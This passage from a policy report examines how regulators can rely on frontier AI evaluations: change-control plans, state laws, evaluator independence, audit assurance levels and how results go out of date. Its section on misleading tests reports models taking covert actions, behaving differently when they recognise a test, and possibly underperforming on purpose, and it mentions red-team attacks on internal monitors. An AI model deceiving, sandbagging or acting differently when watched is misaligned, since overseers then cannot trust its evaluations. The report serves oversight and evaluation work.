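3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the change and explains how the protocol will control the risks.
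4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and authorises both.
5. The manufacturer later makes the change, runs the agreed tests and records the results. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application.

If the new version fails, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A change outside the plan falls under the FDA's ordinary rules and may need a new application. Most changes to the plan itself will also need one.

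The main advantage is that the FDA agrees to the pass mark before anyone knows the results, so the manufacturer can't decide afterwards that a disappointing result was good enough. The manufacturer still runs the tests itself, so the FDA relies on it to follow the protocol and keep honest records.

Congress also wanted to prevent the standard for comparison from drifting as devices are updated. Another manufacturer can use the device as a predicate, but it must compare its product with the version the FDA originally cleared or approved, not one updated under a plan. The EU's AI Office could apply the same principle to safe reference models.

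Plans that specify changes in advance suit narrow products better than general-purpose models. A manufacturer can say that its fracture software will learn to read images from another machine, but a developer often can't say what skills a general-purpose model will gain from its next round of training. The developer could still agree on limits, such as a maximum score on a hacking test, and promise a full assessment if an update exceeded them.

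A plan for updates also doesn't help if the software stays the same while its surroundings change. A hospital might start treating older patients or buy a new scanner. The UK's medicines and devices regulator included this problem in AI Airlock, a pilot that began in 2024 and let companies work through regulatory difficulties with real products. One participant, Newton's Tree, brought a service that monitors AI tools in hospitals for declining performance. Such monitoring can trigger a new assessment even when the manufacturer hasn't changed anything.

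### Who decides that a change is big enough?

Two US states have written triggers for a new assessment into law without defining them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report, and publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a new report.

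The law requires large developers to have a test but lets them choose it. An analysis by the California State Assembly called the bill a very light-touch approach that prescribed no particular standards for these disclosures. Smaller developers of such models must also report on substantially modified versions, but they don't have to explain how they interpret "substantially modified".

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses almost the same wording. The governor signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York is slightly stricter in two respects. It requires large developers to describe their methods "in detail", and it gives them less control over their reporting schedule. Both states require them to submit summaries of any assessments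 of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months by default. In California a developer can set another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, but in New York the state must agree to it.

Neither law expressly requires a new evaluation for each modified version. The report has to summarise the assessments the developer carried out under its own framework, so a regulator should check whether those assessments covered the new version or an earlier one.

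A developer must follow any test it publishes. In New York, a large developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties make a precise framework enforceable, but they also give developers a reason to keep their wording vague. OpenAI uses its governance framework to comply with SB 53, yet the document has no specific test for what counts as a substantially modified model. The nearest equivalents are its grounds for updating a report under EU law and its optional light-touch evaluations. Google DeepMind's two-part test is much easier for an outsider to apply.

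Critics object that terms such as "significant" and "material" let a developer decide whether its own model needs a new assessment. The policies support this objection. Anthropic determines whether its new model is significantly more capable. At OpenAI, a group of the company's own leaders decides unclear cases. Google DeepMind asks whether it believes a gain could undermine its earlier conclusion. Each company makes this decision even though it would have to pay for a new assessment and perhaps delay a release.

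Outside review is only a partial check on Anthropic's judgements. About once a year, the company commissions a review of its compliance with the policy, but that review covers procedure, not whether the company's judgements were right. The policy requires external review of a Risk Report only if the report both covers models above a high threshold for automated research and omits important information from its public version, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers must provide risk analyses and whether those analyses are adequate.

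Developers reply that fixed numbers measure the wrong thing. When Anthropic loosened its rules in 2024, it argued that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that specific methods soon became outdated. It had previously required a sixfold buffer between a model and a dangerous level of capability, but concluded that the science was not mature enough to set the buffer's size. CERRE likewise warns against rigid criteria and argues that routine updates should not normally require a new assessment. Its members include Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from that approach. But CERRE also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification.

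The reply is convincing about computing effort, which is a poor measure of what a model has learned, but it does not show that the developer alone should decide whether a new assessment is needed. A regulator could use a fixed threshold to require a quick check instead of a full assessment, so that a poorly chosen threshold would do little harm. It could also ask the developer to list every change since the last assessment, including any the developer considered too small to count, and to give its reasons. The regulator could then judge whether the old result was still usable after all those changes combined.

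## Whose evaluation is sound enough to rely on?

An evaluation can be a poor basis for a decision even if the model hasn't changed since. The tester may have wanted to stay on good terms with the developer, or lacked the skill, access or time to find a problem, or found one and needed permission to publish it. A regulator has to judge this from the report and from what the tester and developer disclose about their arrangement.

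### What a tester needs

Independence is hard to secure because developers usually decide which evaluators get access to their models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Financial independence is easier to achieve. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the nonprofit lab takes no money from OpenAI for reviewing the company's internal tests, though OpenAI pays for the computing. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that developers pay into a common assessment fund, starting with members of the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association. Evaluators would then depend less on any one company, though their funding would still come from the industry.

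Even an unpaid evaluator wants the developer to invite it back. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor. It also recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and that staff wait before moving between a developer and an auditor.

Evaluators' skill and the time they have can completely change a result. In July 2025 the US testing centre CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. Its experts found two security flaws that they first thought were useless to attackers, and they would have reported them as harmless if they had stopped there. After more analysis, they combined the flaws with another kind of attack and got past the product's protections about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

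OpenAI at first gave METR and Redwood Research only two days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack, though they eventually had six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Readers can rely on the misbehaviour that the team confirmed, but should give less weight to the fact that it didn't find more.

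A tester's access determines which claims they can check. Someone who can only prompt the public version of a model can show that it does something dangerous, but can't establish what it would do without its safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part of a company correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. The auditor might approve a well-controlled public product while staff use a riskier internal model with wider permissions. Or the public product might be secure while the model's weights sit on a poorly protected server, where a thief could steal them and run the model without its safeguards.

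Developers have some reason to limit evaluators' access, because evaluators can leak secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

The last requirement is that the evaluator be free to publish. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether criminals could make its open model gpt-oss-120b dangerous through extra training. Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval before posting its account of the review. METR disclosed this at the top of the account, which helps, but readers still can't tell whether OpenAI would have approved a harsher one.

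Redactions matter less if the evaluator can explain their effect. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found the company's redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A regulator could ask for such a statement in every report it relies on.

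### What each level of assurance supports

*Frontier AI Auditing*, from January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate how much confidence an audit's evidence justifies, not how safe the company is. An auditor could therefore conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. The costs below are the paper's rough estimates, and the last column shows when its authors thought each level would become feasible.

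| Level | Typical length | Typical access | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, incident records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years | All models and decisions, continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
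| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 audit supports the conclusion that a competent team, using standard methods, found no glaring problem in one system. The paper gives the example of three weeks of testing through an API that produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Because the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust, it could miss a capability that takes skill to bring out, a written policy that staff ignore, or a model that the company didn't mention.

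At AAL-2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own evaluations, much as an external accountant repeats some of the internal auditors' work. The auditor also checks that the model it examined is the one on sale. A reader can then believe that, in the areas sampled, the company ran the tests it described, did not pick out the flattering results, and followed its own release rules. The reader must still assume that the sampled areas are typical and that the company isn't deliberately deceiving anyone.

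AAL-3 removes most of the need for that trust. Several accredited auditors work with the company for years, can examine anything, and are paid by someone other than the company. They track its computing power closely enough to say that it has done no secret training run above an agreed size. A reader can believe the auditors would have caught most concealment and would notice a change that invalidated their earlier findings. A company could still fool them by tampering with the monitoring equipment.

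AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company, or a government behind it, will cheat if it can. The idea comes from arms control, and the paper suggests using it to verify an AI safety agreement between the US and China. The auditors would check the computer hardware itself, and several teams would work separately so that no single dishonest team could hide a violation. Some risk would remain from evasion methods that nobody has thought of.

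The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, meaning systems no more than about a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Some of its authors work for organisations that carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would gain from more demand for them. The levels are still useful to a regulator because each comes with a list of what the auditor could have missed. An AAL-1 audit may show conclusively that a model can do something dangerous, if the auditor sees the model do it. To rule out a hidden model, the regulator would need an AAL-3 audit.

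### What a report should disclose

A reader can't assign a level to an audit if the report doesn't describe how the auditor worked. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard set of background information to publish with every evaluation. Evaluators would justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their findings. They would also report six things:

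- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and track record
- what they evaluated and for what purpose, and what would make the result obsolete
- how they ran the test and how to interpret the scores
- what access, time, computing power and money they had
- how they were chosen and who paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can submit corrections.

The researchers scored 20 reports on leading models, published between 2023 and early 2025, for how fully they covered each item. A report scored 0 for an item it left out and 2 for one it covered comprehensively.

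| Item | Average score |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What they evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 |
| Justifications | 1.10 |
| Review | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators are | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Selection and payment (integrity) | 0.15 |

Reports scored lowest on the information that outsiders most need to judge independence. Even a report on OpenAI's o1 model by the UK's AISI, one of the more complete in the sample, scored 0 for selection and payment. The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report could earn full marks for review by admitting that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why.

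Evaluators have since become more open about their terms. Transluce has published the conditions of its work at OpenAI and will document them in its final report, using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends publishing as much as possible, so that other evaluators can judge a test and, where feasible, repeat it. According to AISI, the Canadian paper makes an exception for details that could help someone misuse a model or train one to pass the test, such as questions about chemical weapons. A regulator could ask to see those details in confidence.

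### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on, and it now has three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish, while those in the upper two can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only the top tier has employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator in it so far.

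OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also linked the assessments to its commitments under an accord with the White House. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms.

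| Evaluator and host | Task | Limits on access | Limits on publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question | Reuters |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | A narrow scope | Needs Anthropic's approval | Reuters |
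| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Check whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Mowshowitz |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests. OpenAI approves the staff | OpenAI can request redactions. No results on models used only internally | Transluce |

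OpenAI can limit what the public learns in ways other than redaction. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo would need either the logs or OpenAI's confirmation to publish this. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal.

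Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Delaying publication is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but a regulator who has to decide in the meantime would need the unpublished findings. Transluce will give its complete report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and a regulator could ask for the same version.

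METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help debug training runs, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and mentions a report that Goodfire turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for more than $5 billion. A regulator should treat Goodfire's findings more like a developer's internal tests than an independent audit, though they may be accurate.

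The arrangement with Apollo was in dispute within three weeks. Apollo had planned to send six people for four months to assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

In December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI was treating the audit's scope as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could request more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side has publicly identified a specific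 request OpenAI refused. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, expect Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

If Meinke's description is right, Apollo could say something about the first claim for that model but very little about the third. Before relying on Apollo's findings, a regulator should therefore look for the questions Apollo couldn't answer, which it has promised to list.

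Even with limited inside access, evaluators can find problems that an outsider would miss. METR found several new weaknesses when it attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring. METR and Redwood Research found more when they spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring, in work that METR published in October 2026. Neither team could have tested those systems through a public API.

### Testing by governments

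Government institutes don't depend on developers for income, though they often need developers' cooperation. Ten members, including the US, the UK, the EU, Japan and Kenya, cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It now focuses more narrowly on the science of evaluation, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

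The network's early joint exercises were mainly attempts to improve methods:

- In late 2024, the US, UK and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on its ability to work in several languages, and on whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text.
- In an exercise published in June 2025, members put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered five areas, including privacy, violent crime and attempts to bypass safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and the AI models that scored the answers did not always agree with human reviewers.
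- In mid-2025, members tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on hacking. They concentrated on the difficulties of running such tests and not on the scores.

These exercises give little indication of how much two institutes' results would differ if each evaluated the same model independently. In the multilingual test, for example, different teams handled different languages, so a gap between two teams' results could come from the model, the translation or the reviewers. Reuel, Chim and colleagues found disagreement among public benchmark scores, which suggests that institutes' results could differ too.

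Shared methods should narrow such gaps. In July 2026 the network published guidance for outside evaluators on automated tests. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that these tests use repeatable methods and often have one AI model score another's answers. But AISI's account of the network's discussions lists basic questions that remained open, including which measures to prioritise, what information to share and how flexible report templates should be. In the US, the standards agency NIST has outlined a standard on AI testing that avoids prescribing particular methods because they are changing too fast. The OECD's system for accepting foreign chemical data, by contrast, is based on detailed test guidelines that all its members have agreed.

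No government appears to have committed to accepting another's evaluation of a general-purpose AI model. The US and UK institutes have both tested OpenAI's systems, but under separate voluntary agreements. Formal arrangements exist mainly for products that contain AI. The EU AI Act lets foreign bodies certify high-risk systems if the EU has an agreement with their country, and Singapore's shortened review of foreign-authorised medical devices can cover those that contain AI. Neither would let a regulator adopt AISI's findings about GPT-6 Astra as its own.

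California's SB 53 comes closer to recognition, but only for the duty to report critical safety incidents. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the federal rules then satisfies its state reporting duty by complying with them, and violates California law if it fails to comply. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rules no longer qualify. The provision doesn't cover evaluations, so a developer whose model had passed a federal test would still have to publish its own safety framework and transparency report.

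### When a competent test misleads

An honest, skilled evaluator with good access can still get a wrong answer. For instance, the model may have learned the questions in training, since the online text developers use can include published tests. Researchers at Scale AI checked for this in 2024 by writing more than 1,000 new school maths problems to match a popular public set. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while the most capable ones scored about the same on both sets.

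In a test of dangerous knowledge, leaked questions make a model look more dangerous than it is, which could lead a regulator to restrict it unnecessarily. Leaked questions are worse in a test of safeguards, because a model that has learned to refuse them may still answer similar ones. Secret questions reduce the problem. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a US government programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. But other evaluators can't inspect secret questions for mistakes, so a regulator relying on such a test should ask whether anyone independent has checked them.

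Weak elicitation can make a capability test understate what a model can do. OpenAI recommends that reports describe the software and tools around the model and the exact claim the test was meant to support. A regulator can then check whether the tools were as good as a real attacker's.

Selective reporting can mislead even when every published number is correct. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task 30% of the time, and its developer runs four batches of ten attempts. Each batch has about a 15% chance of containing no more than one success. If the developer published only its lowest batch, it would have about a 48% chance (1 − 0.85⁴) of reporting a success rate of 10% or less. A regulator can guard against this by asking for every run, including abandoned ones, and for the test plan the developer wrote beforehand.

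The hardest problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research measured how often models took "covert actions", deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to their task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that new training cut the rate from 13% to 0.4% for the o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models often reasoned that they were probably in a test. When the researchers reduced that awareness, covert actions became more common, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. OpenAI warned that this awareness could have distorted the results, so a regulator can't treat 0.4% as the rate in ordinary use.

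System cards, the safety reports developers publish with new models, show that the problem continued. In about 13% of conversations in Anthropic's 2025 automated tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo Research examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026 and found such remarks so common that it declined to give a formal assessment. It did not think it could learn much about the model's behaviour without substantial further experiments. Both results cover only suspicions that the models expressed, so the true rates of suspicion could be higher.

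An evaluation can greatly understate how often a model misbehaves even if the model recognises only some of the tests. A model might deceive its users in 10% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test, but in only 1% when it does. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1%, or 2.8%. Its rate in ordinary use could be as high as 10%, more than three times that.

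A model could also deliberately underperform in a test of dangerous capabilities, so, as with weak elicitation, its failures are harder to rely on than its successes. At AAL-2 and above, auditors would use their access to the model's internals to look for deliberate underperformance.

If a model recognised that it was being tested, repeating the test is unlikely to help much, because the model will probably recognise it again. Records of the model's real work are better evidence, since it had less reason to think anyone was testing it. Apollo's claim about internal use at OpenAI depends on such records, so the dispute over Apollo's access affects how far anyone can rely on the rest of its assessment.

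## How quickly do evaluation results go out of date?

Even a competent, independent evaluation eventually goes out of date, and how soon depends largely on what the evaluators found. Reassuring results tend to expire sooner than alarming ones, because someone who tries harder may later get the model to do a dangerous task it failed in testing, or get past safeguards that held. If the evaluators saw the model do something dangerous, that finding remains true of the model they tested.

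### "Can", "cannot" and "is prevented"

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on a simulated 32-step attack against a small company network with no active defences. The model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A regulator could cite those six successes years later as proof of what that version can do. The successes might matter less if, for example, companies fixed the kinds of weakness the model exploited, but no later test could show that the model lacked the ability.

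A finding that a model cannot do something is much easier to overturn. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI reported 38.3% within weeks of the model's release, after turning on two API settings. These settings preserved the model's reasoning, which the official setup had discarded after every move. OpenAI ran the second test itself and may have used different games, so the exact gain is uncertain, but the first score understated what the model could do.

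A finding that a safeguard works goes out of date once someone defeats the safeguard. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts to get past a model's safeguards and all of them fail. If the attempts were independent and equally skilful, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% per attempt, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, attackers making another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. They could then publish the method, which would make other attackers much more likely to succeed.

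AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so a regulator should expect that someone will eventually get past most safeguards. A developer can't remove a capability from weights that people have already downloaded, but it can often repair a safeguard on a model it hosts. After the repair, the earlier test results no longer apply to the safeguard in use.

### The same model with better equipment

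The ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much a result can depend on the setup even when the model's weights stay the same. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, now uses two setups, which it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses features that the developer designed for that model. For OpenAI's models, these features preserve hidden reasoning between moves and condense long sessions.

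The November scores come from ARC Prize's results as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, November 2026 | 54.9% | 98.2% | Mowshowitz |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100.0% | Mowshowitz |

These are the best scores for each setup. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on the standard setup and 98.0% on the adapted one, a far wider gap. The better results also cost less, with GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score costing about $4,100 and its 70.3% score costing $24,200. An attacker would not need a larger budget to do better than a tester who used the standard setup.

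ARC Prize will keep reporting both scores because they measure different things. A regulator needs the standard setup to compare two companies' models, and the adapted one to learn what a paying customer could do with a model. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet responded to OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol by saying that general settings available to every API user are acceptable, but software built specifically to solve the benchmark is not. That rule is sensible for fair comparisons, but tests of dangerous capabilities should also allow software built for a specific task, because a determined attacker may well build it.

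The computing time a model is allowed can also change its result. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) than testers usually allow. The models could also submit answers repeatedly, and in half the runs on the five tests below, the models were told whether each answer was right.

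| Test | Subject | Increase in token budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

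The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The gain on TerminalBench was small partly because the starting token budget was already large. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same test by about 25%. A regulator therefore needs to know what budget produced a score before judging how much a larger budget might improve it.

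On AISI's set of 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues studied were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Models needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of AISI's tasks, so a tester with a smaller budget would have recorded those as failures. For its long-term comparisons, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens. With that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and without it, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

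McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher performance at large budgets, solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably. Testing this year's models with a budget that was adequate for last year's may therefore miss more of what they can do.

There appear to be no comparable public measurements for tests of dangerous biological skills. HealthBench is the nearest of the five, and its scores barely changed, but it measures medical advice, not help with laboratory work. The hacking results may not apply to biology either, because a model often gets immediate feedback on whether an attack worked and can try something else, while laboratory work usually gives slower and less clear feedback. A regulator who receives a low biology score should therefore ask the developer to show how the score changes with a larger budget and better tools.

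### A different model under the same name

A developer can also change a model's weights without changing its name. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview. The newer one completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI knew that Anthropic had supplied a newer version, but a regulator who saw only the product name in the two reports would probably have assumed that both described the same model.

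An update can also make a model worse at a task. Lingjiao Chen and colleagues asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve, partly because the June version was less likely to follow instructions to reason step by step. The drop therefore does not prove that the model had lost the ability to identify primes, and a different prompt might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

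In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) cites that study as evidence that a service can change substantially within months. Zhao notes that besides the weights, instructions and safeguards, a provider can change the documents the system retrieves and which model handles each request. An update to the AI model that scores the answers can also change the results, even if the tested model stays the same.

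Routing requests between models can mislead testers on the very questions regulators care about. Anthropic has said that when a request to Claude Fable 5 triggered its safeguards, the product could pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Someone testing Fable 5's knowledge of dangerous chemistry through the product might therefore have received some answers from the older model. The results could fairly describe what the public would see, but they would be poor evidence of Fable 5's own capabilities. A regulator needs the exact version identifier, the dates of the test, and a statement of which model answered each question.

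### The same model in a changed world

A result can go out of date even if the product doesn't change, most simply because people start using it differently. Zhao describes a study in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading tasks and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a service's requests resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, the model would be right about 87% of the time. If the mix later shifted to half and half, that figure would fall to about 73%. The two original scores would still be correct, but the 87% estimate would be wrong.

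New ways to misuse a model have a similar effect. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the usual methods for estimating cyber risk assume human attackers whose abilities are relatively stable, so they can't account for rapid progress in AI that makes more software flaws exploitable. Suppose a developer judges it acceptable that its model can find a certain kind of flaw, because an expert needs several weeks to turn such a flaw into an attack. If another company then releases a tool that does this in an hour, the first model becomes more dangerous, even though it would score the same on every test.

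An old result can overstate the present danger if defences have since improved. According to AISI, security teams have reported significant advances in using recent models to find vulnerabilities. A company that fixes those vulnerabilities becomes harder to attack. A regulator who imposed restrictions because a model had succeeded against a similar network would then have reason to review them, more by reassessing the defences than by re-testing the model.

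Tests also improve. The longest of AISI's short hacking tasks would take an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, so the test can show only that the model has at least a certain level of skill. METR has added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Anyone who had concluded from high coding scores that these models were good at AI research in general would have to narrow that conclusion.

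### An audit of 40 published studies

Many results are already old when they are published. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) examined 40 studies of generative AI published between July 2025 and July 2026, including 25 journal articles and 14 preprints (papers posted before formal review). For each study, Iacono counted the days between the release of the newest model tested and the study's publication.

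The median was 281 days overall, 395 for journal articles and 56 for preprints. But a recent preprint could still contain old evidence. Three posted on the same day in July 2026 had tested no model less than 455 days old. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one of the models already had a publicly available successor from the same family.

Only seven studies made clear which version of a model they used, and only three clearly repeated some of their work on a successor. A regulator relying on one of the other studies often could not tell whether the model had changed or whether the conclusion still held.

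Iacono argues that a study's age matters less than the kind of claim it makes, and ranks claims by how quickly they are likely to need review:

- Claims about what current models can do, or which is best, are likely to age quickly after a major new release.
- Claims about how a product behaves, such as what it refuses to answer, also age quickly, because the company can change the product at any time.
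- Claims about the kinds of mistake models make vary. A pattern of errors may persist even when the overall score improves.
- Claims about people and institutions, such as how far students trust a chatbot, often last longer.

This ranking is a proposal, since Iacono did not measure how often each kind of claim turned out to be wrong and uses "half-lives" only as a metaphor. One of the paper's examples of large changes between models is a software repair test on which OpenAI reported 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5. The test conditions differed, so the newer model may not account for the whole gap.

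The audit has other weaknesses. Iacono chose the studies to cover a wide range of subjects, so they can't show how common the problem is across the field. All 40 tested an OpenAI model, which may partly reflect how Iacono searched. One person did all the coding, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and finished the paper in two days. The measure can also make a study look more current than it is, because it counts only the newest model tested, even if most of the results came from older ones.

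A regulator can still distinguish an old study from an outdated claim. "This version failed the test in March 2026" will remain true if the researchers recorded the result correctly. "AI models cannot do this" may have been a reasonable summary of the same test at the time, but it needs checking after every major release.

### How fast the frontier is moving

One common measure of progress is a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Researchers track how long the best models' time horizon takes to double. If it doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/*d*) in six months.

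| Measurement | Doubling time | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks, AISI's estimate from November 2025 | 8 months | 1.7 times |
| Hacking tasks, AISI's estimate from February 2026 | 4.7 months | 2.4 times |
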